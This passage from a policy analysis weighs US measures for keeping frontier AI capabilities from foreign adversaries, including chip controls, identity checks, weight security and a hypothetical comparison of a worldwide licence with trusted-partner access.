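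Those exports make the overall policy hard to follow. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the review of certain chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May 11 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. Around that time, according to Anthropic, Alibaba was starting to copy Claude on a huge scale. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted the shipments. But a month after approving them, Commerce cut off Anthropic's customers in Canada and France.

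### What each measure would close

No single measure covers all five ways in which a foreign service could get a model's abilities:

| Measure | What it could hinder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide licence | Disguised accounts, distillation | Foreign customers and staff lose access; allies lose trust |
| Blocking listed countries | Accounts that don't hide their location | Small, since Anthropic already bars China |
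| Identity checks | Disguised accounts, distillation | Privacy; delays for honest users |
| Trusted-partner access | Disguised accounts, distillation | Small firms and independent researchers wait |
| Stronger protection of weights | Theft | Money, and slower work inside the lab |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Training new models, running large ones for many users | Lost sales, heavy paperwork, friction with countries such as Malaysia |
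| Limits on open weights | Downloads of future American models | Independent research; Chinese models fill the gap |
| Vetting foreign staff | Theft by insiders | Slower hiring; researchers may go elsewhere |

Protecting weights looks like the best trade-off in the table, because it places almost no burden on customers and outside researchers. Trump's memorandum of June 5, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies for this purpose. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help secure data centres, test defences and assist with vetting staff. These partnerships are a way to provide the government help that RAND's researchers thought companies would need to stop the most determined states.

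Vetting staff is harder to do well. Officials had considered a ban on foreign staff, but Homeland Security Newswire published a case for a milder policy, under which the government would set clear rules based on the risk of each job. An engineer who can copy a model's weights would face closer checks than one who designs the website. Many leading researchers in the United States come from abroad, so a blanket ban could harm the labs more than most thefts would.

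Identity checks can make copying AI models harder without ending it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once, and that new accounts appeared within hours of a ban. It argues that companies can't stop the copying alone, because the copiers lose nothing when they get caught.

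He proposes punishing them in stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and the president would add financial sanctions if the copying continued. Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt the first stage. Commerce put Zhipu on the list in January 2025, which may have slowed the company, but it has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models for hacking.

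### The parties and their interests

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defends acting case by case. He told the House that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". The best argument for his position is that new models appear every few weeks, while a formal rule can take many months.

In his opening statement at the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone. Kessler was there to defend a request to raise his bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global, so he had a reason to stress what the bureau could do.

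Anthropic's position is closer to the government's than the June dispute suggests. On the night of the order, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would protect Anthropic from another sudden shutdown. A large developer could also afford the testing more easily than a small one.

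OpenAI has cooperated with the voluntary review. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive". OpenAI has also asked the government to share intelligence about copying and to help develop common defences. It had good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials, who had just shown that they could act against its main competitor.

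Civil-liberties groups object mainly to the secrecy. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish its testing framework, and the centre's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of endorsing constitutional rights in its June 5 memorandum without backing them in practice. Both are advocacy groups, but outsiders do need to see the standard to judge whether officials apply it fairly.

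Semafor's columnist replies that there is little to hide yet, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. This argument for secrecy will not reassure foreigners, because the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to need early review, and the NSA also spies on foreign networks.

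Supporters of open weights made their case to NTIA in 2024. GitHub, which hosts software projects, said the evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". Meta, then a leading publisher of open weights, asked officials to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. All three had commercial reasons to want open models. Their comments predate open-weight models that can build complete exploits, so the case for open weights now depends more on their benefits and on the fact that China would publish such models anyway.

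House committee chairmen mostly want to close gaps in the controls on China. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, argued that the Remote Access Security Act would update the law for the digital age by treating rented computing like a physical chip, Taiwan's United Daily News reports. His argument is sound but incomplete. A Chinese company can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns, but his committee exists to investigate China and has little reason to dwell on the drawbacks for anyone else.

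The law firms agree that the new rules will be a burden. According to Crowell & Moring, cloud companies have relied for nearly 20 years on the understanding that selling computing power isn't an export. The law firms sell advice on export rules, so uncertainty brings them business. Their doubts about BIS's authority still deserve attention, because no court has settled the question.

Allied governments want access that Washington can't cut off overnight, as President Macron told Trump in June. In his own memorandum, Trump ordered his agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. France presumably wants at least the same protection for its own forces. The memorandum also includes an order for the State Department to plan how to share findings about foreign AI with allies, which might win back some trust without the United States giving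 up much.

The Chinese government opposes American technology controls and closed models, and says it does so on behalf of poorer countries that want to catch up. Chinese companies would also benefit if other countries adopted their open models. China can retaliate against controls, most effectively by limiting exports of critical minerals. According to Just Security, the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, so a control on AI could hurt American manufacturers outside the AI industry.

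### A worldwide licence or trusted partners?

If a developer has a new model that is unusually good at hacking, the government could require a licence for every foreign user, or the developer could limit access to vetted organisations in the United States and abroad.

In a hypothetical case, a foreign military intelligence service with free access to the model carries out 120 extra intrusions before its own models catch up. Defenders with free access find and fix enough flaws to prevent 200 other intrusions in the same period, and all intrusions do equal harm.

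| Option | Service's access blocked | Intrusions prevented | Defensive successes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worldwide licence, developer can check nationality | 70% | 84 | 80 | +4 |
| Worldwide licence, developer can't check and shuts the model down | 100% | 120 | 200 | −80 |
| Trusted partners only | 90% | 108 | 50 | +58 |

The working licence blocks only 70 percent because the service can still use American front companies. It also excludes foreign defenders, who do 40 percent of the useful repairs in this example. The trusted partners do 75 percent of the repairs, so giving access only to them loses the other 25 percent.

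Trusted-partner access wins here, but several facts could change that:

- Nationality checks. In June Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, which put it in the third row. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. With reliable checks, a licence would no longer mean a shutdown.
- Who makes the repairs. If the partners did less than 48 percent of the useful work, the licence with nationality checks would be better. This could happen if the list had many large banks but few of the volunteers who maintain shared code. Trump's June 2 order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, which would widen the circle at home but not abroad.
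- Leaks. The partner programme stays ahead of the licence until the service gets more than 55 percent of the access it wants through careless partners.
- How much the service wants the model. If it would gain fewer than about 56 intrusions, perhaps because its officers distrust American models, restricting nothing would be best.
- The harm from a military intrusion. If each one did more than 12.5 times as much damage as an intrusion that defenders would have stopped, even a complete shutdown would beat trusted partners.

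If Chinese open-weight models caught up in three months instead of six, both the service and defenders would gain less from the American model, because both could use the Chinese one sooner. Every number in the last three columns would halve, and the ranking would stay the same. The harm from broken contracts and offended allies, which is not in the table, would not shrink, so a shorter lead makes any restriction harder to justify.
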